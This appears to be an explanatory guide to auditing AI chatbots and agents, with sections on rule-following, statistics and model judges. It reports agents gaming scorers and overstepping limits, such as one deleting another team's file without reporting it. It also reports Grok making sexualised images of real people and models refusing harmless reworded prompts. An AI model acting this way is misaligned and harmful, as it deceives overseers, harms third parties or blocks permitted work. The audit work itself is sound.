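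These figures are stronger evidence that models break their companies' rules than that Anthropic's models behave better than Google's. The rules differed by company, and a company with vague or easy rules will score better. Google's rules came from a 2022 paper on Sparrow, an earlier research chatbot, so when a Gemini model breaks one, Google hasn't necessarily broken a promise to Gemini's users.

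The team deliberately kept a mix of prompts that would draw out both good and bad replies, so 75.9% isn't an estimate of how often GPT-4.1 follows the rules in ordinary use. GPT-4.1 also wrote the prompts, supplied the trial answers and scored them during the search, so the final set may be especially good at finding GPT-4.1's weaknesses and may miss some of Claude's.

Comparing models on the same rule avoids the first of these problems. OpenAI's rules say that refusals should be brief and never preachy. OpenAI's own models did well on this rule. Claude models otherwise did well on OpenAI's rules, but they often gave long refusals that could seem judgemental.

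Results for another rule revealed a fault in the scoring. OpenAI's rule on imminent harm requires the model to try to prevent the harm, but also to admit its lack of expertise and give only generic advice. Most models scored badly on it. When Ahmed and colleagues read the judges' explanations, they found that the judges had applied the wording literally and marked replies as failures for explaining how to perform CPR, advice that might save a life.

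That error alone could not explain the whole gap of 5.7 percentage points between OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's document has 46 rules, each with 20 prompts. Even if the judges had wrongly failed every reply under this rule, correcting them all would raise a model's score on the document by only 2.2 points (1/46). But the judges may have made similar mistakes on other rules, and the team reported close readings of only a few. The team released the prompts, replies and ratings, so anyone can look for more mistakes. The models tested, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are now several generations old.

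### Agents that cheat

An agent uses tools to carry out tasks rather than just answering questions, so an auditor has to give it a task. The AI-security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, and it includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the test runs each model through 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times.

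Cheating here includes an agent tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crossing a boundary it should have respected. In one example, an agent had to free up space in a storage area that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1%, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. The rates were much higher for xAI's Grok 4.7 (50.9%) and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash (62.8%). The gap between the two Google models is much larger than the gap between the best models from Google and OpenAI, so a buyer can't judge a model by its maker alone.

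Gray Swan calculates the share of runs with cheating in each of the 25 scenarios, then averages the shares. An agent that cheats in one run out of five in a single scenario and never in the others scores 0.8%. A few runs can therefore change the order at the top of the ranking. Faisal puts the margin of error for Claude Opus 5.5 at 1.2% to 7.8%. The gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash is far too large for a few runs to explain.

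A model that does well on one hazard may do badly on another. The tracker also measures indirect prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an agent reads. Google's newest models were among the strongest on that test, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was among the weak ones. Nvidia is working with Gray Swan on further tests.

By its own account, Gray Swan funds the public tests with its own money and has written rules on conflicts of interest. It also sells private evaluations to AI developers, the kind of company it ranks. It publishes its charts and data for free reuse, with results by model and environment, and gives readers a way to report errors. It keeps the test items private so that they don't end up in training data. Readers can recompute an average from the published results, but they can't judge whether a disputed shortcut should have counted as cheating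 without seeing the task.

### What the auditors made public

Of the seven audits, SpecEval is the easiest to check, because anyone can download what the models wrote and how the judges rated it. Publishing the plans from GAO's tests in full would be irresponsible, so the public has to rely on the agency's reputation and its account of how it verified them. CCDH campaigns openly and says its earlier research is helping Oregon's lawsuit against OpenAI, so readers have more reason to want the full replies and labelling rules.

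| Audit | Public evidence | Claim it best supports |
|---|---|---|
| Full Fact | Questions, benchmark answers and analysis | Existence proof; comparison of answers over time |
| EBU and BBC | Scoring criteria, results and examples | Rate for the news questions asked; comparison of assistants |
| CCDH and CNN | Results and quoted replies | Existence proof; comparison of chatbots |
| CCDH, teen accounts | Test design, counts and examples | Existence proof; rate for 30 difficult questions |
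| GAO | Summary of results, with platforms under letters | Existence proof |
| Ahmed and colleagues | Prompts, replies and judges' ratings | Comparison of models on the same rules |
| Gray Swan | Results by model and environment; tasks private | Comparison of agents on the same tasks |

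## What do public conversations with a chatbot reveal?

Scripted audits, such as CCDH's test of ChatGPT's teen accounts, cannot establish how often real teenagers ask about suicide. In an observational audit, the auditor samples real users' conversations with the system and labels the replies, instead of writing prompts. If the sample is representative, the share of harmful replies in it estimates their prevalence, or how often they occur in actual use.

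Chatbot conversations are hard for outsiders to study because most are private and only the company has the logs. Outsiders can study only what users say in public, what they donate or what somebody has released. Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, is unusual because it has a public account on X, Musk's social network. Anyone can tag the account under a post, and its answer appears in the same thread.

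In late December 2025, X users began asking Grok in large numbers to undress or sexualise real people in photos, and Grok posted the results. X limited image generation to paying subscribers on 9 January 2026, and on 14 January it announced a block on editing real people into revealing clothing. (The EU opened a formal investigation.)

### From two million conversations to 1,526

In *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026), Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou of Delft University of Technology measured how much of this abuse continued after the restrictions. They set up ten X accounts that visited Grok's replies page at random times every day. Each visit returned roughly the 20 most recent conversations, and together the visits returned about 60,000 a day.

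| Step | Conversations left |
|---|---|
| Collected from 19 February to 27 March 2026 | 2,039,067 |
| Grok generated an image | 51,477 |
| The images were still online for labelling | 50,041 |
| A model flagged the conversation as abusive | 2,643 |
| A person confirmed it | 1,526 |

Qwen3.5, a model that can read both images and text, judged whether the user had explicitly asked for a sexualised image of a real person and whether Grok had complied. A human annotator then read all 2,643 flagged conversations and rejected 42% of them. Without that step, the team would have reported a rate of 5.3% instead of 3.05%.

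Fontana and colleagues give the result as 2.94% to 3.05% of conversations with a generated image. The range reflects two ways of counting, not a margin of error. The lower figure leaves out 57 conversations in which the user claimed to be the person in the photo, and so may have consented.

The real uncertainty is larger, because users or X had removed the images in 1,436 conversations before the model could label them. If all of those conversations were abusive, the rate would be 5.8%. That's very unlikely, but abusive images are probably more likely than others to be removed.

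The model may also have missed some cases. In a check of 200 conversations, it caught about 98% of those the researchers considered abusive, but only 100 of the 200 came from the 47,398 conversations it hadn't flagged. If 1% of the unflagged conversations were abusive, there would be another 474 cases and the rate would be 4%. The sampling is also slightly uneven. Each visit returned about the same number of conversations whether Grok was busy or quiet, so a conversation from a quiet hour was more likely to be selected.

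The 1,526 cases of abuse came from 839 users, nine of whom accounted for a fifth of the cases. Banning those nine would have removed a disproportionate share of the abuse, at least until they opened new accounts. The confirmed cases make up about one in 1,300 of all requests to Grok, but a larger share of conversations with a generated image.

Real conversations also contain requests that an auditor might not think to script. In 28% of the confirmed cases, the user asked for the person to be shown in a particular costume, typically attaching a second picture of the outfit. In 15%, the user asked to change the fabric, such as by making a dress transparent. Only 5% asked for swimwear. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok largely ignored requests for bikinis after X's January announcement but still put women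 in leotards. An auditor running a scripted test in March that relied on "put her in a bikini", the phrase from the January news stories, might well have concluded that X had solved the problem.

### Three million images in eleven days

CCDH had studied the height of the episode, from 29 December to 8 January. It drew a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok generated on X in that period. With the help of an AI tool, it labelled 12,995 of the sampled images (65%) as sexualised, according to the table in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. From that share, CCDH estimated that Grok had generated about three million sexualised images in total. The sample included 101 sexualised images that appeared to show children, from which CCDH estimated a total of about 23,000.

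A random sample of 20,000 is easily large enough for the first estimate. The second is less certain, because each image in the sample represents about 230 on X. Misjudging someone's age in ten images would change the estimate by about 2,300.

CCDH's definition of a sexualized image has a bigger effect on its estimate of three million. The definition covered sexual poses and fluids, but also "a person in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing" (quoted in Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*). CCDH didn't look at the prompts, so its figure can include images of invented people and of users who asked for pictures of themselves. On 31 December, Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, and an image like that would count.

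Conger and colleagues made a separate estimate for the *New York Times*. They used two AI models to find sexualised images of women among 525,000 images from the first week of January, and checked a selection by hand. They conservatively estimated that such images made up 41% of the 4.4 million that Grok posted in nine days, or 1.8 million. The two teams used different samples and definitions but both estimated millions of images, so the order of magnitude is probably right.

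### Can 65% and 3% both be right?

*Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a report for the European non-profit AI Forensics, used Google's Gemini to label 20,000 images from the last week of December and 1 January. Just over half showed someone in minimal attire, such as underwear or a bikini.

| Audit | Period | What it sampled | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | Images | People in minimal attire | 53% |
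| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | Images | Sexualised images of anyone, real or invented | 65% |
| Conger and colleagues | 1 to 7 January | Images | Sexualised images of women | 41% |
| Fontana and colleagues | 19 February to 27 March | Conversations with a generated image | Explicit requests to sexualise a real person that Grok fulfilled | 2.94–3.05% |

The results from CCDH and the Delft team don't conflict, because the two groups measured different things. CCDH would count a photorealistic picture of an invented woman in swimwear on a beach, but the Delft team would not. CCDH counted images, while the Delft team counted each conversation once, however many images it contained. CCDH sampled from everything Grok generated on X when image generation was open to nearly everyone. The Delft team sampled recent conversations from a period when only subscribers could ask for images.

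For the same reasons, the ratio of the two figures doesn't show that X's restrictions eliminated 95% of the abuse. Fontana and colleagues have no data from before the restrictions and say they can't tell whether prevalence rose or fell. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) provides better evidence of a change. It reports that the share of images with people in minimal attire had fallen below 10% by 13 and 14 January. That is a large drop on a similar measure from the same organisation, though some of it may reflect the change in who could use the feature rather than better safeguards.

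These percentages don't cover Grok's own app and website, where users generate images in private. AI Forensics found far more explicit material there, including full nudity and sexual acts.

### Deleted posts and the people in them

By 15 January, only 29% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still accessible on X, according to Engadget. An auditor who began collecting that day would have missed most of the worst cases. Observational auditors therefore have to collect posts as they appear, which is hard without the platform's cooperation.

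X refused the Delft team's application for data under the EU's Digital Services Act, which provides a route for researchers who study systemic risks. The team acknowledges that its ten accounts probably broke X's rules, though its university's ethics board approved the study. Marsh writes in *Sexualized images on X* that X also blocked research by the campaign group AlgorithmWatch. Musk sued CCDH in 2023 over an earlier collection of X data. A court dismissed the case, and an appeal was pending in January 2026.

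The people in the images had not consented to the images or the research. Fontana and colleagues anonymised the users, ran Qwen3.5 on their own computers and don't share the data, but they name the celebrities whom users targeted most often. They had only one person check the flagged conversations, to limit how many people saw disturbing material. However, annotators in their trial had disagreed about whether some images were intimate or showed a real person, so a second reader might have reached a different total.

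The team published its prompts but not the conversations, so outsiders can't recompute the 3% figure. Publishing only identifiers works for licensed text, but in this case it would create a directory of abusive images. Some form of supervised access for other researchers is probably the most anyone could offer.

### Donated conversations

Other chatbots have no public replies page, but their users can share their own records. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) recruited 300 people who used the EU's data-protection law to request their ChatGPT histories and then donated them. Such histories can cover months of someone's use, which a scripted audit can't easily imitate.

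Donors are unlikely to be typical users, though. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) describes an earlier study in which 767 of 2,884 eligible people completed the study and donated their ChatGPT histories. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) compared 237 people who donated their Character.AI chats with participants who didn't. Donors had used the service for longer and disclosed more about themselves, but they used it less intensively and had lower well-being. The researchers corrected statistically for these differences, but the correction's reliability depends on its assumptions about why people decline to donate.

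Donors could also redact sensitive passages before uploading their chats in that study, which is fair to them but may remove what an auditor most needs to see. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026), an audit of how companion chatbots respond to vulnerable users, began with 553 donated transcripts and kept 145 after the researchers removed short ones and role-play unconnected to the user's real identity. The transcripts from one service, Replika, had a median length of 30 turns but a mean of 564, because a few were very long. A failure rate per turn would mostly describe those few users. Donated chats can show that a failure happens, but they are weak evidence of how common it is.

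### What developers publish about private chats

OpenAI can sample chats from nearly all ChatGPT users. For *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues took one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations. One model removed personal details, and another sorted each message into fixed categories, using up to ten earlier messages as context. Nobody on the team, including the co-authors from Duke and Harvard, read any messages. In June 2025, 73% of messages were unrelated to paid work, and over the whole sample 1.9% were about relationships and personal reflection.

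OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) continues the series with messages up to September 2026. Anyone can download the figures, but recomputing them would require the messages or at least their individual labels. OpenAI adds a little random noise to the published totals so that nobody can infer whether a particular person's chats are included.

Outsiders can test how the model used by Chatterji and colleagues labels messages, but they cannot check the study's sample. The researchers published most of their classification prompts and compared the model's labels with human ones on WildChat, a public collection of conversations that users of another chatbot agreed to share. They also released labels for 100,000 WildChat messages.

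OpenAI's *Download data and methodology* explains that some shares differ between Signals and the 2025 paper because Signals samples from all messages, whereas the paper sampled conversations first. Both exclude deleted conversations, banned accounts, people who opted out of model training and users who gave their age as under 18. These exclusions make sense for a study of the economy, and most protect privacy, but a safety auditor would particularly want to know about teenagers and people OpenAI banned for misuse.

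*Clio* (2024), Anthropic's system for studying conversations with Claude, groups conversations by topic without starting from a fixed list. A model describes what each user wanted, software groups similar descriptions, and a model summarises each group. The system discards groups with too few chats or users, and another model checks the summaries for personal details. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) shows that such summaries can still leak private information, so publishing more detail carries risks. Much of what Anthropic publishes is harmless, such as the finding in its *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) that personal use of Claude rises from about 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends.

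Developers sometimes publish figures on safety too. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users that July, so this would be roughly a million people. No outsider could have produced this estimate. OpenAI warns that small changes in measurement can alter the figure considerably because such conversations are so rare, and that later figures may not be comparable.

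The same page reports that, after recent updates, ChatGPT's replies in conversations about suicide and self-harm fell short of OpenAI's standards an estimated 65% less often. It doesn't give the failure rate in real use before or after the updates, so an outsider can't tell whether the rate dropped from, say, 20% to 7% or from 1% to 0.35%.

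## How much does a published percentage tell?

A failure rate of 6% is less exact than it sounds, because it depends on which prompts the auditor chose, on chance in the replies and on the judge's mistakes. Published figures often come with no estimate of how much these factors affect them. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 articles on AI benchmarks, which found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

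Suppose the auditor tests another medicines chatbot by sending it 200 prompts, five times each. A judge model flags 60 of the 1,000 replies, or 6%, as failures.

### Five replies to the same question

The standard error is the typical distance between a measured rate and the true one. If the 1,000 replies were independent, like coin tosses, it would be √(0.06 × 0.94 / 1,000), or about 0.75 percentage points. Going 1.96 standard errors either side of the measured 6% gives a 95% interval of about 4.5% to 7.5%. If she repeated the audit many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate.

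But the replies aren't independent. A chatbot that gets the warfarin question wrong once is likely to get it wrong again, so the fifth reply adds much less information than the first. The within-prompt correlation measures how alike the replies to one prompt are. It is 0 if knowing one reply's label doesn't help predict the others, and 1 if all five always get the same label. If it is 0.6 and one reply to a prompt fails, another reply to that prompt has a 62% chance of failing, compared with 6% for a reply picked at random.

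The design effect is the factor by which this repetition inflates the variance, the square of the standard error. Here it is 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.6 = 3.4, so the 1,000 replies give about as much precision as 294 independent ones (1,000 / 3.4), and the interval widens to about 3.3% to 8.7%.

Adjustments of this size occur in practice. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) calculated standard errors for Anthropic's models on a reading test that asks many questions about each passage. Allowing for the shared passages made the standard error three times as large. The auditor would have a similar problem if 20 of her 200 prompts were variations on warfarin and ibuprofen.

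Sending the same prompts more often barely narrows the interval. With 50 replies per prompt instead of five, the auditor would pay ten times as much, and her interval would still run from about 3.4% to 8.6%. Doubling the number of prompts would narrow it much more.

The right interval also depends on the claim. NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 summary of guidance from the US standards agency, distinguishes a system's performance on a fixed set of questions from its performance on the wider population of similar questions. If the auditor claims that the chatbot fails about 6% of the time on these 200 prompts, the choice of prompts adds no uncertainty, and the interval is about 5.1% to 6.9%. If she means prompts like these in general, the interval is 3.3% to 8.7%. The interval that treats all replies as independent is wrong for both claims.

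Comparing two chatbots on the same prompts can be more precise than measuring either alone. Suppose a rival fails 3% of the time. If the auditor treats the two results as unrelated, the difference is 3 points with a margin of 3.3, so it could be chance. But both chatbots usually fail on the same hard prompts. If their failures have a correlation of 0.5 across prompts, the margin shrinks to about 2.4 points and the difference is probably real. For this reason, Miller recommends analysing the differences question by question. Readers can do this only if the auditor publishes the label for every prompt.

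### When the judge is wrong

So far, the auditor has assumed that the judge's labels are correct. To check them, she needs the judge's sensitivity, which is the share of true failures it flags (say 85%), and its specificity, which is the share of good replies it passes (say 97%).

Even a judge that wrongly flags only 3% of good replies produces many false alarms when good replies vastly outnumber bad ones. If 37 of the 1,000 replies are true failures, the judge catches about 31 of them and wrongly flags about 29 of the 963 good replies, so nearly half of the 60 flagged replies are fine. With this judge, a chatbot that never failed would still appear to fail 3% of the time.

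Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend reversing this calculation with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

corrected rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the medicines audit, the corrected rate is (0.06 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.03 / 0.82, or about 3.7%. The correction also divides the margin of 2.7 points by 0.82, which widens the interval to roughly 0.4% to 7%.

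Even that interval is too narrow, because it assumes that the auditor knows the judge's error rates exactly. In practice, she has to estimate them by having people label some of the replies. Lee and colleagues provide an interval that includes this extra uncertainty.

| What the interval allows for | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Chance, with all replies independent | 6% | 4.5% to 7.5% |
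| Repeated replies to each prompt | 6% | 3.3% to 8.7% |
| The judge's errors as well, if known exactly | 3.7% | 0.4% to 7% |
| The judge's errors, estimated from 100 failures and 200 good replies labelled by people | 3.7% | 0% to 8% |

With this judge, the raw failure rate is too high when the true rate is below about 17%, and too low when it is above that. A published rate of 6% could therefore make a fairly safe chatbot look worse than it is, while the same judge would make a very bad one look better.

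Correction can fail badly when the judge is weak. The formula's denominator, 0.82 here, measures how well the judge separates failures from good replies. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses, and dividing by a small number magnifies any error in the other figures. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) used judge models to mark exam answers from two small open models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. In biology, one judge's denominator was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's.

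An auditor comparing two models might reduce human labelling by measuring the judge's error rates on one model and reusing them for the other. When Fiedler tried this, one comparison ranked the worse model higher with high confidence. A much smaller mismatch would matter in the medicines audit. Suppose a rival chatbot is just as safe, but the judge wrongly flags 6% of its good replies instead of 3%, perhaps because the rival writes more bluntly. Correcting with the judge's error rates for the first chatbot would put the rival's failure rate at 7.2%, about twice the true figure.

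Judges may also do worse on unusual replies than on the ones their makers tested them with. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) describes this for replies to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. In that paper, four safety judges did on average only slightly better than chance when measured against human labels.

### Zero failures

If an auditor sends 300 different prompts once each and finds no failures, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, which would mean that the chatbot will certainly never fail.

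If a model passes all 300 independent trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%. At that rate, the chance of 300 passes in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so 1% is the approximate 95% upper bound. The rule of three, which divides 3 by the number of trials, gives nearly the same answer.

*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* reports that drug-safety specialists use this rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial, and that regulators require it. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to reviewing such evidence, adds that readers should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked. The same applies to chatbots, since a judge that rarely detects failures will produce many audits that report no failures.

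At a million conversations a day, a 1% failure rate would mean 10,000 daily failures. The auditor would need 30,000 independent trials without a failure to lower the upper bound to 100 a day, and three million to lower it to one.

The bound applies only to prompts of the kind she tested. If 1,000 of a million daily conversations are about mixing medicines, her 300 clean results suggest at most about ten failures a day on that subject. They provide no bound on failures in the other 999,000 conversations.

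An auditor who sends 60 prompts five times each and sees no failures can't count the 300 replies as 300 independent trials. Failures may cluster by prompt, and with none to examine, she can't estimate how strongly. The cautious choice is to count the 60 prompts instead, which puts the upper bound on the failure rate at 5%.

### The same request in other words

None of these intervals accounts for the auditor's choice of wording. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) measured how much wording matters. They took 370 harmful requests from two public collections and prepared each in five forms: the original English, a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of English and Chinese, and an indirect or hypothetical question. They sent all 1,850 prompts to five models and used Claude to judge whether each reply gave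 useful help with the request.

The most dangerous rewording was not the same for every model. The team compared each of the four rewordings with the original for each model, and only six of the 20 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference. In most of those six, the rewording led to safer replies. An auditor who looked only at averages might conclude that wording hardly matters.

But which requests failed depended on the wording. Depending on the model, 5.4% to 13% of the requests got a safe reply in the original wording and an unsafe one in at least one other. To check whether this was chance, Zhou and colleagues sent the original prompts five times to two of the models. None of the 370 requests switched from safe to unsafe for either model, which puts the 95% upper bound on the rate of such switches at 1%. They had set the temperature to zero to reduce randomness, so an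 ordinary chatbot would probably vary more.

The percentage for Gemini 2.5 Pro depends heavily on what is measured. The model gave unsafe help with 14.9% of the requests in their original wording, and the average across all five forms was about 10%. But 27.8% of the requests got unsafe help in at least one form. For an auditor, the average is more relevant to users who each ask once in their own way, while the 27.8% is more relevant to someone who keeps rephrasing until the model helps. As with CCDH's long conversations with ChatGPT, more attempts can raise the second figure but not lower it.

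Three of the four rewordings relied on the same Chinese translation software, so the five forms are a narrow sample of the ways people write. The indirect questions also kept the original intent only 82% of the time, according to the judge, which may explain some of the safer replies. The models are also old by now. Testing only one wording can miss failures even when the average barely changes between wordings, and this is the finding that matters for other audits.

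Rewording also made models too cautious. When the team put 250 harmless prompts through the same process, models answered the original but refused another form for between 6% and 18% of them. The format of the answer can matter too. One point of dispute over an audit of ChatGPT Health was whether the chatbot had to pick from fixed options.

### How steady are model judges?

A judge model is also a language model with a prompt, so its verdicts may vary by chance or with the wording of its instructions.

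Chance seems to be the smaller problem, at least for simple pass-or-fail questions. In *The Stability Trap*, Shergadwala (2026) had four models judge whether AI-written texts, such as performance reviews, followed instructions on matters like length and tone. Each model judged each of 320 texts 90 times, and agreed with itself more than 99% of the time on average.

The judges' reasons were much less stable. When the question was whether a review stayed within 200 words, a judge's most common word count for a text appeared in only about 19% of its runs. A judge might count 185 words once and 192 the next time, and pass the text both times. Reasons can reasonably differ when a judge assesses friendly tone, because several phrases may be evidence of it, but a text has only one word count. Shergadwala advises using ordinary code for anything it can check. In the medicines audit, a script could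 reliably check whether a reply contains the word "bleeding", leaving the judge to decide only whether the warning makes sense.

Changing the judge's instructions has a larger effect. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) gave judges records of AI agents at work and a written safety policy, then reworded the policy without changing its meaning. Three people checked that the versions were equivalent. The main test used four small models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek as judges, of the kind auditors choose because they are cheap.

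The policy rewrites changed up to 9.1% of verdicts, beyond the changes that occurred when the judge was rerun. For three of the four judges, the edit with the largest effect was moving an exception from the middle of the policy to a separate section at the top. For a larger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, the rewrites changed no more verdicts than rerunning did.

The judges responded to real changes in the rules. When the team replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, between 32% and 71% of verdicts changed, nearly always from unsafe to safe. That was several times as many as changed after meaningless edits, so Weng and colleagues seem too harsh when they argue that judges react about as strongly to such edits as to meaningful ones.

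Still, a few percent matters a lot when failures are rare. If rewording the judge's instructions without changing their meaning changed 2% of the verdicts in the medicines audit, all in the same direction, the 6% failure rate would become 4% or 8%. In tests of such rewording, between 18% and 43% of the changed verdicts were on clear cases, where human labels agreed under both a strict and a lenient standard. An auditor can check for this with little extra work by rewording the instructions a few times and publishing all the resulting rates.

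### Comparing models without an answer key

Calculating sensitivity and specificity requires human labels, and many auditors have none for their language or subject. In *When No Benchmark Exists*, Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) propose three checks for comparing models without them. They applied the checks to SimpleAudit, their own open-source tool, in which one model plays the user, the model under test replies, and a judge model grades the conversation.

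They first tested whether the score responds to a known difference in safety. They ran eight Norwegian scenarios on ordinary models and on versions of them whose tendency to refuse had been removed. When capable models acted as user and judge, a randomly chosen run of the ordinary version scored higher than one of the altered version at least 89% of the time.

In the next check, the model under test had the largest effect on the scores, at 0.52 on a scale of explained variation, but the simulated user (0.28) and the judge (0.25) also mattered. These effects overlap, so they don't have to add up to 1. A very capable simulated user was a disadvantage, because it pushed even the safer models into failure and removed the differences between them.

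Finally, they checked whether the scores stabilise over repeated runs. For the ordinary models, a single run was typically 8.3 points away from the ten-run average on a 100-point scale, which is a good reason not to compare models on one run each. The average of nine runs was within 0.9 points, but that gap is small partly because the same nine runs were included in the ten-run average.

Gautam and colleagues compared Borealis, a model for Norwegian, with Google's Gemma 3 on 36 scenarios, as a public agency might before choosing one. At the largest size, Borealis scored 43.7 out of 100, six points more than Gemma, and had fewer critical failures (15.3% against 22.8%). On the language scenarios, however, Borealis had more critical failures than Gemma at three of the four sizes. An agency that cares most about those scenarios might reasonably choose Gemma, or decide that even 43.7 is too low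 and choose neither.

The three checks can show that a score responds to differences between models and isn't mostly noise, but not that the scenarios represent what Norwegians will ask a public agency, or that the judge is right about what counts as a critical failure. Gautam and colleagues leave that to experts in the field. Removing refusals is only one way to make a model less safe, so a tool could pass the first check and still miss bad advice given politely.

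### Does the metric measure what its name says?

The medicines chatbot auditor's 6% is the share of replies without a warning. She might call it the "dangerous advice rate", but her rule accepts a referral to a pharmacist, so a chatbot could say that ibuprofen is perfectly safe with warfarin, add "but check with your pharmacist first", and pass. The share of replies without a warning may be a reasonable stand-in for dangerous advice, but a more accurate name would let readers decide for themselves.

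The problem gets worse once companies try to improve the score. Ulurmak and Kurban, who reviewed 373 studies of AI evaluation and safety, connect this to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. A developer could bring the medicines chatbot's failure rate to zero by adding the pharmacist line to every reply, without improving any of the advice. A model that refuses everything will score perfectly on a set of harmful requests. Zhou and colleagues' harmless prompts help catch such a model, because it would fail all of them.

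An average also depends on how many prompts of each kind the auditor includes. Suppose 150 of the 200 prompts are about common painkillers and 50 are about rare combinations of drugs, and suppose that in real use 95% of such questions are about common painkillers. Chatbot A is the one with the 6% failure rate (before any correction for the judge), and chatbot B is a competitor:

| | Common painkillers | Rare combinations | Average in the audit | Average in real use |
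|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 2% | 18% | 6% | 2.8% |
| Chatbot B | 5% | 6% | 5.3% | 5.1% |

B looks slightly safer in the audit, but A would fail much less often in practice. The ranking would depend on the mix of prompts even if every label were correct and every interval narrow.

Weighting by real use isn't always right either. If mistakes about the rare combinations are much more likely to kill someone, a hospital should probably prefer B. Counting each prompt equally is also a choice of weights, though auditors seldom present it as one. If an auditor publishes the failure rate for each kind of prompt, the hospital and the ordinary patient can each work out the average that matters to them.

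## Can the same result be obtained again?

Suppose the auditor found in March that her chatbot failed 6% of the time. If a sceptic re-runs the audit in September with the same 200 prompts, five replies to each and the same judge, and gets 9%, it may be that neither of them made a mistake.

Chance explains only a small part of the gap. Two audits of an unchanged chatbot will rarely match exactly, but because these two used the same prompts, their rates should be within about 1.3 percentage points of each other 95% of the time. This assumes that the replies to each prompt are as alike as before (a within-prompt correlation of 0.6). A September result of 7% would be unremarkable, but a result of 9% means something has probably changed.

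The different result could come from the judge model, since its developer may have updated it over the summer. The sceptic can check this by having the judge label the March replies again, if the auditor saved them. If it still flags about 6% of them, the chatbot has changed.

### What changes between March and September

Companies update their models often. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, cite a test that asked models whether a number was prime. When OpenAI replaced the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with the June versions, scores shifted by as much as 60%. OpenAI doesn't always roll out changes to ChatGPT to everyone at once, so two people who ask the same question on the same afternoon may be using different versions. In the past, the company also hasn't always announced these changes.

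The company can also keep the same model but rewrite the hidden system prompt, or add a filter that blocks some replies before they reach the user. An outsider can't tell a better model from the same model with a stricter filter.

Some chatbots also adapt to what they know about the user. Hsu, in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*, describes an MIT team that studies this. The researchers said it was too early for firm conclusions about bias or accuracy. An auditor can avoid this by opening a new account for every test, but her results then describe what a new user sees, not what someone sees after telling the chatbot about their heart condition over several months.

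### Claude's answers to voters

The sceptic may also have used a different channel. That question came up in the autumn of 2026, when the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good tested what seven AI services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Gemini, told American voters. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that the testers took their questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions and had collected 151,872 answers by late October. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were outdated or wrong on a stated fact, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. About a third of Claude's answers were outdated or wrong, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's.

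Anthropic objected that part of the test had used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive, as NPR reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (November 2026). The non-profit replied that it had found similar results on the web interface.

Anthropic's objection is reasonable in principle, because most voters use the app. Wang and colleagues found an average gap of 3.4 points between the two channels, which is far too small to explain the difference between Claude and ChatGPT, but safeguards written specially for elections could have a larger effect. The web results are therefore the right evidence, but their strength depends on the number of answers collected. With 100 web answers, a rate of one in three would have a margin of error of about nine points either way, so rates described as "comparable" could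 still differ. Counts of right and wrong answers for each channel would let readers judge for themselves.

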